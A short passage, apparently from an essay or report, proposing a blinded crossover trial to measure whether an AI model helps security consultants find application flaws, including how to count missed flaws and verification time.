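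A better trial would give each consultant two similar applications with known flaws. Half of the consultants would use the model on the first application and half on the second, so that practice and small differences between the applications would affect both conditions equally. Judges who don't know which reports involved the model would count the real flaws, false alarms and missed flaws. The recorded time would have to include checking the model's findings, since a model that saves ten hours of searching but adds twelve hours of checking makes the work slower.

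A member could run a small trial comparing consultants' work with and without the model, and it wouldn't have to wait for OpenAI. TrustedSec and NCC Group both planned to evaluate the models anyway, and either firm could publish the totals without naming a client. The most useful number for a buyer would be how many flaws the consultants found on their own but missed when they had the model, because a tester who trusts an agent may stop looking too soon.
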